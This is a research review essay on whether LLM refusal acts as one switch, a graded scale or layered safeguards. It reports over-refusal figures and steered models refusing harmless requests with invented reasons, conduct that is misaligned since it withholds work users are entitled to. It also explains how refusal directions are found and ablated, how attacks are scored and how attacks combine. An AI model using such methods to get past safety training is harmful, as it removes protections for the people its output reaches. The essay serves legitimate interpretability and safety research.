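# Is Learned Refusal a Single Switch or Layered, Graded Resistance?

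## What refusal is and how it is trained and measured

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Companies that offer these models as assistants train them to decline some requests, such as those for help with building a weapon or defrauding a stranger. Researchers call this behaviour refusal. A refusal can be a stock apology, a deflection or a reasoned explanation, as long as the model does not do what the user asked.

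A model trained to refuse to explain a dangerous procedure can often still explain it once something disables the refusal, because refusal training does not erase the model's knowledge. People have found many ways to disable refusal, but it is less clear exactly what they are disabling. The network might hold one variable that is either on or off, one that acts by degree, or several mechanisms that can substitute for one another. The experiments on this question come from different areas of research, but they use the same terms for training stages, network parts and scores.

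### How a chat model learns to refuse

Developers first pretrain the network on a vast body of text, adjusting its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives and does not consistently answer questions. Developers then turn it into a chat model through further rounds of training, together called post-training.

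The Allen Institute for AI publishes its data and intermediate models, so the size of each training stage is known for its Olmo 3 family. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion more chosen for skills such as mathematics and code, then on 50 or 100 billion from long documents. These stages took about 47 days for the larger model, on up to 1,024 processors. Post-training took about nine days, including repeated runs to tune the settings.

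Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations. It learns to refuse from examples that pair harmful requests with polite refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a 2023 result by Bianchi and colleagues that making about 5% of the examples refusals was often enough to produce safe answers to about 95% of harmful prompts. Developers can also change how much weight training gives to harmful and harmless requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) writes the quantity that training minimises as α times the error on harmful requests plus (1 − α) times the error on harmless ones. A larger α makes the model safer but possibly less useful.

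Preference training comes next. The model sees two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. The common method, direct preference optimization, trains the model directly on these pairs, without a separate model to grade answers. For a harmful request, the better answer is a refusal. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) tried refusals written by people and refusals the model produced under a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), and chose the model's own.

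In the final stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a second model trained on human rankings, or a fixed rule when answers can be checked. OpenAI's earlier models learned to comply fully or decline outright, but the company used this stage to change how its models refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a reward for GPT-5 equal to helpfulness times safety, each scored from 0 to 1. For example, a detailed dangerous answer with helpfulness 1 and safety 0 would get a reward of 0. With safety 1, a general overview with helpfulness 0.6 would get 0.6, and a curt refusal with helpfulness 0.1 would get 0.1. Training therefore favours partial answers when they are safe. This graded behaviour doesn't show that the underlying mechanism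 is graded, since a network could still make an all-or-nothing decision about which kind of answer to give.

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, compared base models with their finished versions and concluded that most refusal comes from post-training. On one set of harmful prompts in several languages, the Llama 3.1 base model gave unsafe answers 19.8% of the time and the chat model 0.8%. Two newer base models fit that conclusion less well, with unsafe answer rates of 1.5% for Qwen3.5 and 0.4% for Apertus v1.5 on the same test. Garbled replies, which no judge would call harmful, may partly explain these low rates. But pretraining and post-training have also become less distinct, and Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data into the later part of pretraining. Data used at that stage can have lasting effects. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*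 (2026), later preference training or reinforcement learning on mathematics eroded refusal less in models whose pretraining ended on safety-related text than in models whose pretraining ended on ordinary web text.

### From activations to a first word

Nearly all these models are transformers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream, typically a list of several thousand numbers. It starts as a representation of the token alone. Every layer then adds to it twice. Attention heads copy in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network (also called an MLP) transforms what is at that position and adds the result. Because information passes between all these components through one shared vector, an experimenter can read or alter it at any layer. Its values during a run are called activations. They change with every prompt, whereas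 the model's weights stay fixed after training.

A direction is a fixed vector in the model's activation space, and the component of an activation along it is a single number. Removing a refusal direction suppresses refusal, and adding it induces refusal. Researchers usually find this direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. Ablation means setting a component to zero or to a neutral value. Steering means adding a chosen multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs.

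After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

Take a model with only two live options for the first word of its answer: "I", which begins "I cannot", with logit 5, and "Sure" with logit 2. The probability of "Sure" is e² / (e² + e⁵), or about 4.7%. The log-odds of complying, log(p / (1 − p)), come to −3, which is just the difference between the two logits. Now let some pressure add 3 to the log-odds, and then add 3 again, and again:

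| Log-odds of complying | Probability of complying |
|---|---|
| −3 | 4.7% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 95.3% |
| 6 | 99.8% |

Equal shifts in the log-odds of compliance produce unequal changes in the compliance percentage. A smooth change in log-odds can therefore look like a sudden flip on a chart of compliance, and a real change near 0% or 100% can be almost invisible.

### Scoring refusal

The simplest way to detect a refusal is to search for stock phrases. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) counts an answer as a refusal if it contains any of twelve phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". The paper pairs this with a classifier, a second model that labels the answer safe or unsafe. For quick checks, it uses a third measure that doesn't require a written answer: the log-odds of the summed probabilities of tokens that typically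 begin a refusal. A higher value means a refusal is more likely. In one small Gemma model, a single token was enough to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Because the measure depends only on the first token of the answer, it suits models whose refusals open in a predictable way.

These scores can differ on the same answer. When asked for proof that the Earth is flat, one of Arditi and colleagues' altered models offered to help and then explained why the Earth is round. Phrase matching doesn't count that answer as a refusal, even though it contains nothing harmful. Another altered model began with a standard refusal and then outlined the crime it was asked about. An intervention can evidently remove refusal phrases without producing harmful help, so a study that counts only those phrases will overstate its effect.

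*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of evaluator matters by running eight evaluators from published work on the same 1,040 answers, which two Llama models had given under an automated prompt attack. The share judged successful ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator and the model. All eight agreed on 928 answers, but the other 112 included 39 of the 48 that a human annotator, the paper's first author, counted as real successes. Llama-2 looked more vulnerable under one evaluator and Llama-3 under another, while the human labels showed hardly any difference. Some of the judgments were plain errors, as when OpenAI's moderation tool flagged a number of refusals, mostly of requests about bombs and other weapons. All eight evaluators still rated ablation of the refusal direction far above the prompt attack, although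 the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points. A difference of a few points between two studies with different judges is therefore weak evidence that the results really differ.

Classifiers have their own biases. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), the classifier Llama Guard 3 matched the human consensus on 94.8% of 97 answers, and all five of its errors counted a safe answer as compliance. It erred in the same direction in Wan and colleagues' study, with 20 false alarms and 3 misses. It is unclear whether refusal or harm is harder to judge. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that human and model judges disagreed about whether an answer was acceptable in 3% of tasks, but about whether it was a refusal in 8% of the tasks in two of its test sets. Neuwinger and colleagues found the reverse when they compared model judges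 with one another. The judges agreed closely on refusals of harmless requests but only moderately on harmful compliance, mainly because the primary judge also counted partial help as compliance.

Most studies report a compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers. Researchers call it the attack success rate when they apply an attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that this rate estimates a probability that has no definite meaning until a study specifies which requests it covers, what counts as success and under what conditions the attacker works. One such condition is the number of tries. When Neuwinger and colleagues put harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B inside a series of different adversarial framings, the attack success rate was 20% on the first framing and 60% when success on any of ten framings counted.

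A model could score perfectly on all these measures by declining everything, which is why careful studies also report over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. The two need not trade off one for one. On harmful requests translated into some sixty languages, Neuwinger and colleagues recorded 0.4% attack success for both GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-27B, but over-refusal of 31.8% for the former and 3.5% for the latter. (Human reviewers endorsed only 65% of the supposedly harmless labels, so both over-refusal figures may be too high.)

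Training method makes a difference too, as Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, showed by post-training the same base models in several ways. For Gemma-2-9B the results were:

| Training | Attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning | 7.9% | 0.8% |
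| Preference training | 0.0% | 31.6% |

The preference run needed paired answers, so it used a somewhat different training set. The columns also use different scoring methods, a classifier for attack success and phrase matching for over-refusal, so a hedged answer could be counted as neither.

### Four kinds of pressure, and the filters outside the model

Researchers press on refusal in four ways, which call for very different access.

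| Pressure | What the experimenter varies | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to activations | How strongly to add or remove a direction | The weights, and control of the program that runs them |
| Changes to the prompt | Framing, language, length or number of examples | Ordinary use; some automated searches also need the weights |
| Repeated attempts | Number of tries at one request | Ordinary use, with enough queries |
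| Changes to weights | Amount and kind of further training, or the size of a direct edit | The weights, or a provider's fine-tuning service |

Researchers outside the companies therefore get their evidence about activations from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Evidence about prompts and repeated attempts also covers hosted models, which people use through a company's website or programming interface. The classes are not strictly separate, since Arditi and colleagues proved that ablating a direction throughout a run is equivalent to a particular one-time edit of the weights.

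Learned refusal is stored in a model's weights, so it is present wherever the model runs. The provider of a hosted model can also add separate filters, which screen the user's request or the model's answer and block what they flag. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Security Leaderboard* that providers usually add defences beyond the model's own safety training, so a test through the provider's interface measures both together. A product that resists almost every attack might combine weak learned refusal with a strong filter, or the other way round. A filter around the model also does not imply a second refusal mechanism inside the network. To observe learned refusal alone, an experimenter has to run the model with the filters off, which for outsiders generally means running an open-weight model on their own machines.

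## What the rival models of refusal claim and predict

Whether refusal is a switch or a set of layers combines three questions: how many internal variables decide whether a model refuses, whether refusal breaks down abruptly or gradually as pressure rises, and whether one mechanism can take over when another fails. Any combination of answers is possible. For example, a single variable can have a graded effect, and several layers can fail almost at once.

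### Number, abruptness and backup

Much of the published argument is about how many directions control refusal. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* repeats the common view that a single linear direction governs refusal in a transformer. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, where they report several independent directions and whole cones of directions that control refusal. Neither view settles whether the response is abrupt. A single direction is compatible with graded refusal because the component along it can take any value, and Wollschläger and colleagues' definition of a refusal direction requires the probability of refusing to rise steadily as the experimenter adds more of it.

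Single-direction and multi-direction accounts of refusal can both be partly right. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions the model lacked the knowledge to answer. The two types shared a dominant direction, but each also had its own specific parts.

Counting components also doesn't show whether any of them is a backup. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) traced refusal in three small models to a "gate" in an intermediate layer, which starts the process, and later attention heads that amplify the signal. Disabling the gate suppressed most of the later contributions he tested, so these parts work in series. If two stages each failed independently 10% of the time, refusal would fail 19% of the time if it needed both, but only 1% of the time if either could produce it alone.

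For one mechanism to back up another, both must also cover the same requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that some refusals persisted after ablation of a safety-derived direction, mainly in non-safety categories. This could mean that different mechanisms handle different requests and none backs up another.

Researchers first saw components compensating for one another in tasks unrelated to refusal. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), knocking out one attention layer during factual recall caused another to increase its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation to be imperfect and noisy. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose that some components oppose a signal all the time, so removing the signal also removes the need for that opposition, and the output falls by less than expected.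 This would explain the apparent compensation without a dormant backup that switches on.

They tested this on true-or-false judgements in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the effect on the verdict. They reduced that signal in steps, from its normal value through zero to its opposite, and measured the contribution of later components at each step. A dormant backup's contribution should stay flat until the signal falls far enough and then rise, whereas a standing opponent's should change in proportion to the signal. Of 81 components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Straight lines fitted to three of the steps predicted the steps in between fairly well, although other smooth curves might have too.

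The models with two such neurons did show true redundancy. At low doses, disturbing both neurons changed the later components by more than the sum of the effects of disturbing each one alone, because when only one was disturbed, the other still carried part of the signal. Refusal may not work the same way, but the experiment shows why refusal that persists after an ablation is only weak evidence of a second safeguard.

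### The models stated exactly

The switch model has one internal variable, *s*, with two states:

refuse if *s* = 1; comply if *s* = 0

Under the switch model, an attack on a given request either sets *s* to 0 or leaves it at 1. A failed attack makes no partial progress that another attack could add to, so two attacks that each fail on a request should also fail on it together. If each attack fails alone but the two succeed together, that is evidence against the switch model, provided the experimenter has repeated the trials enough to rule out luck in the sampling of words. A graded quantity that flips the switch at a certain level could explain this result, but the switch model would then be the single-scale model with a sharp cut-off, because the graded quantity would determine the outcome.

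The single-scale model gives each request a starting point, *b*, and lets every pressure add a push, *u*:

log-odds of complying = *b* + *u*₁ + *u*₂ + …

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula of this kind. One push is proportional to steering strength, and the other grows with the number of examples in the prompt, though less than proportionally. The paper tests the formula mainly on whether a model's yes-or-no answers match an assigned personality, which is not the same as refusal. Across five such tests, predictions for held-out steering strengths correlated with the observed probabilities at 0.98 on average.

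Psychologists have an older version, called signal detection theory. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains, an observer reports a signal whenever the evidence, a single number, exceeds a threshold. Applied to refusal, the evidence is how harmful a request looks to the model, and the model refuses when that number is high enough. The theory usually assumes that the evidence follows a normal distribution. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the averages for harmful and harmless requests, in units of their spread. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. If *H* is the share of harmful requests refused, *F* the share of harmless requests refused, and *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, then

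*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A model that refuses 90% of harmful and 10% of harmless requests has a *d*′ of 2.56 and a *c* of 0. If some pressure raises the threshold by 1.04, the model refuses only 59% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, while *d*′ stays the same. Pressure that only moves the threshold therefore changes refusal of both kinds of request in the same direction.

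Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models for this pattern, using eight families of system prompt that stressed different priorities. The choice of family explained about 29% of the variation in the criterion that other factors did not explain, but only 8% of the corresponding variation in sensitivity. All 13 models were more inclined to refuse under prompts stressing refusal than under prompts stressing direct answers. Three of the models were tested on 30 requests or fewer, so their individual figures are rough. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, found that an uninformative image moved refusal of harmful and harmless requests in the same direction in all 14 model settings where it clearly changed both.

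This supports the single-scale model only modestly. Any pair of refusal rates yields some *d*′ and some *c*, so only their relative changes count as evidence. The criterion moved much more than sensitivity did, but a layered model could also produce that pattern if an attack disabled a safeguard that caused over-refusal.

In the layered model, a request gets an answer only if every mechanism fails to stop it:

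probability of complying = *f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₙ

Here *f*₁ is the probability that mechanism 1 fails, *f*₂ is the probability that mechanism 2 fails when mechanism 1 has failed, and so on. If the mechanisms are independent, each *f* is that mechanism's own failure rate. If they always fail on the same requests, *f*₂ is 1 and the second mechanism adds no protection.

Layered refusal can fail suddenly. If a model complies only when five independent mechanisms all fail, compliance is about 3% when each fails half the time. It rises to 59% when each fails 90% of the time and to 95% when each fails 99% of the time. Pressure that weakens all five together therefore has little visible effect at first and a large one later.

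An intervention that disabled just one mechanism and removed refusal altogether would be evidence against the layered model. But it is hard to know that an intervention affected only one mechanism. Several might all act by writing to the same direction in the residual stream, and ablating that direction would block them all. It is also hard to establish that two mechanisms are independent. Wollschläger and colleagues point out that two perpendicular directions can still interact, because changing the component along one can alter the component along the other in later layers.

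### Two attacks on the same model

Suppose that a model complies with 1% of harmful requests at baseline and with 10% under either of two attacks, A and B. What happens when someone applies both depends on how they combine:

| How the attacks combine | Working | Combined compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed on the same requests | B adds nothing to A | 10% |
| They succeed independently | 1 − 0.99 × (0.90 / 0.99)² | 18% |
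| They add on a hidden normal variable | −2.33 + 1.04 + 1.04 = −0.24 | 41% |
| They add in log-odds | −4.60 + 2.40 + 2.40 = 0.20 | 55% |
| Two safeguards, each attack disables a different one | 1 × 1 | 100% |
| Two safeguards, both attacks disable the same one | 1 × 0.10 | 10% |

The model refuses 99% of requests at baseline, and each attack alone leaves 90/99 of those refusals in place. If the attacks succeed independently, the model still refuses 0.99 × (90/99)², or about 82%, of requests when both are used, so the combined success rate is about 18%. Under the switch model, that rate could also be slightly higher. If A and B never succeeded on the same request, except for the 1% that needed no attack, the total would be 1 + 9 + 9 = 19%. This is the maximum for a pure switch, as long as neither attack undoes or assists the other.

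If two attacks each raise compliance from 1% to 10% on their own, their predicted combined effect depends on the scale on which their effects add. In log-odds, each attack adds about 2.40, and the two together raise compliance to 55%. On the normal curve, 1% lies at −2.33 and 10% at −1.28, so each attack adds 1.04 and the two together raise compliance to 41%. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the assumed shape of the hidden variable, which researchers often choose for convenience.

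The layered figures assume two independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, which gives the 1% baseline. Disabling one safeguard raises compliance to 10%, the failure rate of the other. Using attacks A and B together eliminates refusal if they disable different safeguards, but compliance stays at 10% if they disable the same one.

Both single-scale results are well above 19%, the most that the separate gains could add up to, even though the model has only one variable. So a combined effect larger than the sum of its parts does not by itself prove that there are layers. Whether two effects count as more than additive depends partly on the scale. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives three definitions of "no interaction" between two treatments. Applied to A and B, they give 19% if differences in the response rate add, 55% if odds ratios multiply, and 100% if the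 rates themselves multiply. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* makes the same point about genetics, where any non-linear rescaling of an additive trait creates apparent interactions, given enough data.

Overlap between the attacks' separate successes does not show which model is right either. If every request has a sharp threshold and A and B push all requests equally hard, each attack alone succeeds on the same requests, the ones nearest their thresholds. The switch model predicts that the two together will succeed on 10% of requests, but on a single scale the pushes add up and carry many more requests past their thresholds.

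If the single-scale model doesn't specify the scale's shape, a single pair of attacks cannot refute it, because some shape will fit any combined rate above 10%. A third attack makes a better test. If A and B disable the same safeguard, C disables the other, and each gives 10% alone, the layered model predicts 10% for A with B and 100% for A with C. The single-scale model predicts the same rate for every pair, whatever the scale's shape, because pushes that are equal alone must remain equal in combination. Averages can mislead, since A might push hard on some requests and C on others, so an experimenter would need to compare the attacks request by request.

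Rescaling also cannot remove a reversal, in which a pressure raises compliance when applied alone but lowers it when another pressure is present. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains that a change of scale can eliminate an interaction only if the lines on its graph do not cross. A reversal would therefore count against a model in which pressures add together on a single scale.

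### Reference rules from drug research

Pharmacologists have argued for about a century over what two drugs should do together if they do not interact. Under Bliss independence, one of two rules that became standard, the share of cells surviving both drugs is the product of the shares surviving each. *Mathematical modeling of multi-drugs therapy* gives the example of drugs that inhibit a virus by 50% and 60%. Together they leave 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% unaffected, so the combined inhibition is 80%. Applied to surviving refusals instead of surviving cells, this rule gives the 18% for attacks A and B. The layered model applies the same multiplication to safeguards to get the 1% baseline.

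Bliss also allowed for overlap. In the formula that *Drug Combinations* reports, *r* measures how strongly susceptibility to one drug correlates with susceptibility to the other. At *r* = 0 the drugs are independent, which gives 18% for A and B. At *r* = 1 the weaker drug adds nothing to the stronger, which gives 10%. An *r* of 0.5 gives about 14%.

Loewe additivity works with doses. If dose *a* of one drug alone produces some effect, and dose *b* of another alone produces the same effect, then any mixture of doses *x* and *y* for which

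*x*/*a* + *y*/*b* = 1

should produce it too. Suppose that 4 units of one attack, or 10 of another, bring compliance to 50%. Loewe's rule predicts the same 50% from 2 units of the first with 5 of the second. This agrees with addition in log-odds when each attack's push is proportional to its dose. It need not agree when the push levels off, as it does for examples in a prompt in Bigelow and colleagues' formula.

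Nyhoegen, Bonhoeffer and Uecker (2024), in *The many dimensions of combination therapy*, went back to the original papers and found that Bliss meant his rule for drugs with different targets, while Loewe meant his for drugs with the same target. Critics of Bliss's rule often cite the sham experiment, a thought experiment in which a researcher accidentally adds more of the first drug instead of a second drug. Loewe's rule correctly predicts the effect of the larger dose, but Bliss's generally does not.

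The sham experiment would be a useful control for refusal. If pushes are proportional to dose and add in log-odds, doubling A should raise compliance from 10% to 55%, the same as adding B. If A has already disabled one of two safeguards, doubling it should leave compliance at 10%, while adding an attack on the other safeguard should raise it to 100%. Steering strength and the number of examples suit this test well because they have an obvious dose, unlike changes of framing or language.

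In *What is synergy?* (2015), Tang, Wennerberg and Aittokallio describe a 1992 meeting in Saariselkä, Finland, where researchers agreed that no reference rule was best for every case, and that anyone claiming a greater-than-expected effect should name the rule they used. Tang and colleagues add that little is known about whether the usual mechanistic explanations for the two rules are true. If a combination of attacks fit Bliss independence, that would be a reason to look for separate mechanisms inside the model, but those mechanisms would still have to be found.

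### Sharp thresholds behind smooth averages

Averaging over requests that each switch abruptly from refusal to compliance can produce a gradual curve, so a gradual curve doesn't show that the underlying process is gradual. For example, a model might refuse each of ten requests completely below some level of pressure and answer it every time from that level up, with the levels being 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8.

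| Pressure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share answered | 0% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 90% | 100% |

The average probability of compliance rises in a rough S-shape, although each request's probability is always either 0 or 1. With thousands of requests, the curve would look smooth. If the thresholds followed a logistic distribution, the average would match the single-scale formula exactly, and nobody could tell from that curve alone whether each request changed gradually or all at once.

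Toxicologists have long read dose-response curves this way. *The Emergence of the Dose–Response Concept in Biology and Medicine* credits J. W. Trevan with the LD₅₀, the dose lethal to half of an exposed population, which he introduced as the field was coming to treat the curve as a record of how susceptibility varies between individuals. The same problem arises in research on learning. Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022), in *Slow or sudden*, show that averaging results across animals that each learn suddenly, but at different times, produces a learning curve that looks slow and steady.

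Requests differ in how strongly a model must be steered before its response changes. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) steered Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, at every whole-number strength in a range and recorded the lowest one that changed its response to each request. The median strength needed to make the model refuse harmless requests was 1 for one set that sounded risky, 3 for another, and 5 for ordinary instructions. Pooling those sets would make the curve of refusals against steering strength more gradual, even if the response to every request flipped sharply. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that their formula fits averages of model behaviour better than the raw data, so its smooth curves don't show how the model behaves on individual prompts.

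A sharp change in average compliance is safer to interpret than a gradual one. The slope of an average is the average of the slopes, so it cannot be steeper than the steepest individual curve. If average compliance across many requests jumps within a narrow range of pressure, compliance with at least some of those requests must rise that sharply too.

Testing one request at a time brings a different complication, because it can make a gradual change look abrupt. Experimenters often use greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable next token. Suppose a model is choosing between "I" and "Sure", and pressure moves the log-odds of "Sure" from −0.1 to 0.1. The probability of "Sure" rises only from 47.5% to 52.5%, but under greedy decoding the model goes from always starting with "I" to always starting with "Sure". To see whether the change is really abrupt, an experimenter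 has to read the log-odds directly or sample many answers at each level of pressure.

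## Removing or adding one direction

Most of the support for the switch model comes from Arditi and colleagues, who showed that a single direction could turn refusal off or on in a range of chat models. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the April 2024 post that announced the result, describes how they first tried to trace the circuit of attention heads and neurons that contribute to refusal. They found a rough outline but learned little from it, so they looked instead for a feature, a property that the model represents in its activations, whichever components compute it. They supposed that many kinds of harmful request activate the same "should refuse" feature partway through the network, and that this feature causes the model to refuse. If so, erasing the feature should block refusal and adding it should cause refusal.

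### How the direction is found, removed and added

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on harmful and harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the tokens just after the instruction, where the model has read the whole request but has not begun to answer. At each layer and each of these positions, they subtracted one average from the other:

*r* = average on harmful instructions − average on harmless instructions

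The result is called a difference-in-means vector. Whatever the two sets of instructions have in common cancels out, leaving what differs on average, whether or not it relates to refusal. The post therefore makes no claim about what the direction represents, which might be harm, danger, or nothing a person would recognise.

This gives one candidate direction for each combination of layer and position, or 160 for a model with 32 layers and five such positions. The team tested each candidate on held-out instructions. They kept the one whose removal suppressed refusal most, provided that adding it induced refusal and removing it barely changed the model's predictions on harmless instructions. They excluded the last fifth of the layers because a direction that close to the output might only represent the word "I". Removing it would stop the model from writing "I cannot" without affecting whatever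 made it refuse.

In the work behind the post, the team chose vectors only for how well removing them suppressed refusal. Adding those vectors also induced refusal, an effect the selection did not guarantee.

To remove a direction from an activation *x*, the experimenter measures the component of *x* along it and subtracts that much of it. If *r̂* is *r* rescaled to length 1, then

removal: *x*′ = *x* − (*x* · *r̂*) *r̂*

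addition: *x*′ = *x* + *r*

Suppose activations had only two numbers, averaging (5, 4) on harmful instructions and (2, 0) on harmless ones. Then *r* is (3, 4), its length is 5, and *r̂* is (0.6, 0.8). The average harmful activation has a component of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.2 along *r̂*. Removing the direction sets that component to 0 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Adding *r* to the average harmless activation gives (5, 4), the harmful average.

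Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction at every layer and token position, so that no component could write it back. They also added it at every token position, but only at the layer it came from.

### Results in thirteen models

The team tested 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. They tested removal on 100 harmful instructions and addition on 100 harmless ones. The unmodified models refused nearly all the harmful instructions. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusal and produced unsafe answers across families and sizes. Adding it made the models refuse ordinary requests, sometimes with invented reasons. For example, when asked why gamification matters in education, the altered Gemma 7B replied that gamification was inappropriate for education and could be harmful.

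On tests of general knowledge, science and school mathematics, models with the direction removed mostly scored within the margin of error of the originals. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, where scores fell by 1 to 3.5 percentage points in the largest model of each family. Some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models learn to refuse. This selectivity matters because if removal had damaged the models generally, the loss of refusal would have shown little about refusal in particular.

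Researchers have since found similar effects in newer models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), a study of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, reports that removing a refusal direction made the models refuse less, and adding it made them refuse more. On a test of hazardous knowledge, removal lowered a measure of refusal on open-ended questions but hardly changed the probability of the correct letter on multiple-choice ones. So removal affected refusal without noticeably affecting what the model knew. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a refusal direction in each of three small models, and a single intervention on it made the Qwen3 and Gemma models begin every answer with a refusal word. This result is harder to interpret because the directions lie late in the network and correspond closely to the opening words. Arditi and colleagues had excluded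 late layers to avoid this ambiguity.

Removal can also change the form of a refusal without producing an answer. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) ablated some of the features that make up the refusal direction in Gemma-2-9B, at one late layer. Formal refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 75% of responses, while 15% were now deflections and only 10% were neither. This does not contradict the 2024 result, because the intervention was much narrower than removing a whole direction throughout the network.

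### The system prompt complicates the result

Arditi and colleagues also tested some of the altered models on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. They ran each model with and without its default system prompt. The table shows compliance with the direction removed in both cases:

| Model | With default system prompt | Without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
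| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama-2 7B answered 36 requests with the system prompt and 127 without it. Qwen 7B answered only seven more with the system prompt than without it.

Arditi and colleagues suggest that this difference between Llama-2 and Qwen comes from the content of their default prompts. Llama-2's prompt includes an explicit instruction to avoid harmful and unethical content, whereas Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant. A model without its refusal direction might still decline a request because it is following a written instruction, much as it would follow an instruction to answer in French.

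This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The two families differ in training as well as prompts, so the table alone cannot separate the effect of a prompt's wording from the effect of a model's readiness to obey it. The explanation also leaves open how the instruction acts inside the network. It might act through a separate instruction-following mechanism, or the prompt might shift refusal onto a slightly different direction that the original vector misses. Recomputing the direction with the system prompt in place would test the second possibility.

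Either way, the result fits the switch model poorly. If the direction were the only switch, removing it would make the model comply whatever the system prompt said. In Llama-2, something other than the component along that direction was enough to keep most refusals in place. This fits the layered model if instruction-following is a second safeguard, and the single-scale model if the prompt pushes towards refusal and partly offsets the removal. The Qwen results fit all three models, since the prompt has no safety instructions for a second mechanism to act on.

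### From two interventions to one cause

The argument for a single switch has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Removing the direction abolishes refusal, so the direction is necessary.
2. Adding the direction produces refusal, so the direction is sufficient.
3. Therefore, one internal variable decides whether the model refuses.

The Llama-2 results limit the first premise to certain conditions. But even if both premises held everywhere, the conclusion would not follow.

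Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a small circuit in which components A and B both feed into C. C is active if either of them is, and only C connects to the output. Disabling just A or just B changes nothing, because the other still activates C. Disabling C stops the behaviour, and activating C produces it. C is therefore both necessary and sufficient, even though the behaviour has two separate causes, A and B.

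The refusal direction could be downstream of every detector of harmful requests. Suppose one model has a single detector that misses 1% of harmful requests, and another has two independent detectors that each miss 10%. In both models, any detector that fires writes to the refusal direction, so both refuse 99% of harmful requests. Removing the direction takes refusal to 0% in both, and adding it takes refusal to 100% in both. The models differ only when an experimenter disables one detector, which reduces refusal to 0% in the first model and 90% in the second.

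A defender of the switch view can accept this and reply that the switch is the point where the detectors' signals meet. That reply is good enough for someone editing activations, who has to control only one variable. It is less useful for predicting the effect of changing only the prompt, because the change might get past one upstream detector and not the other. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* reports separate directions for different categories of refusal, which suggests that upstream causes may also differ by type of request.

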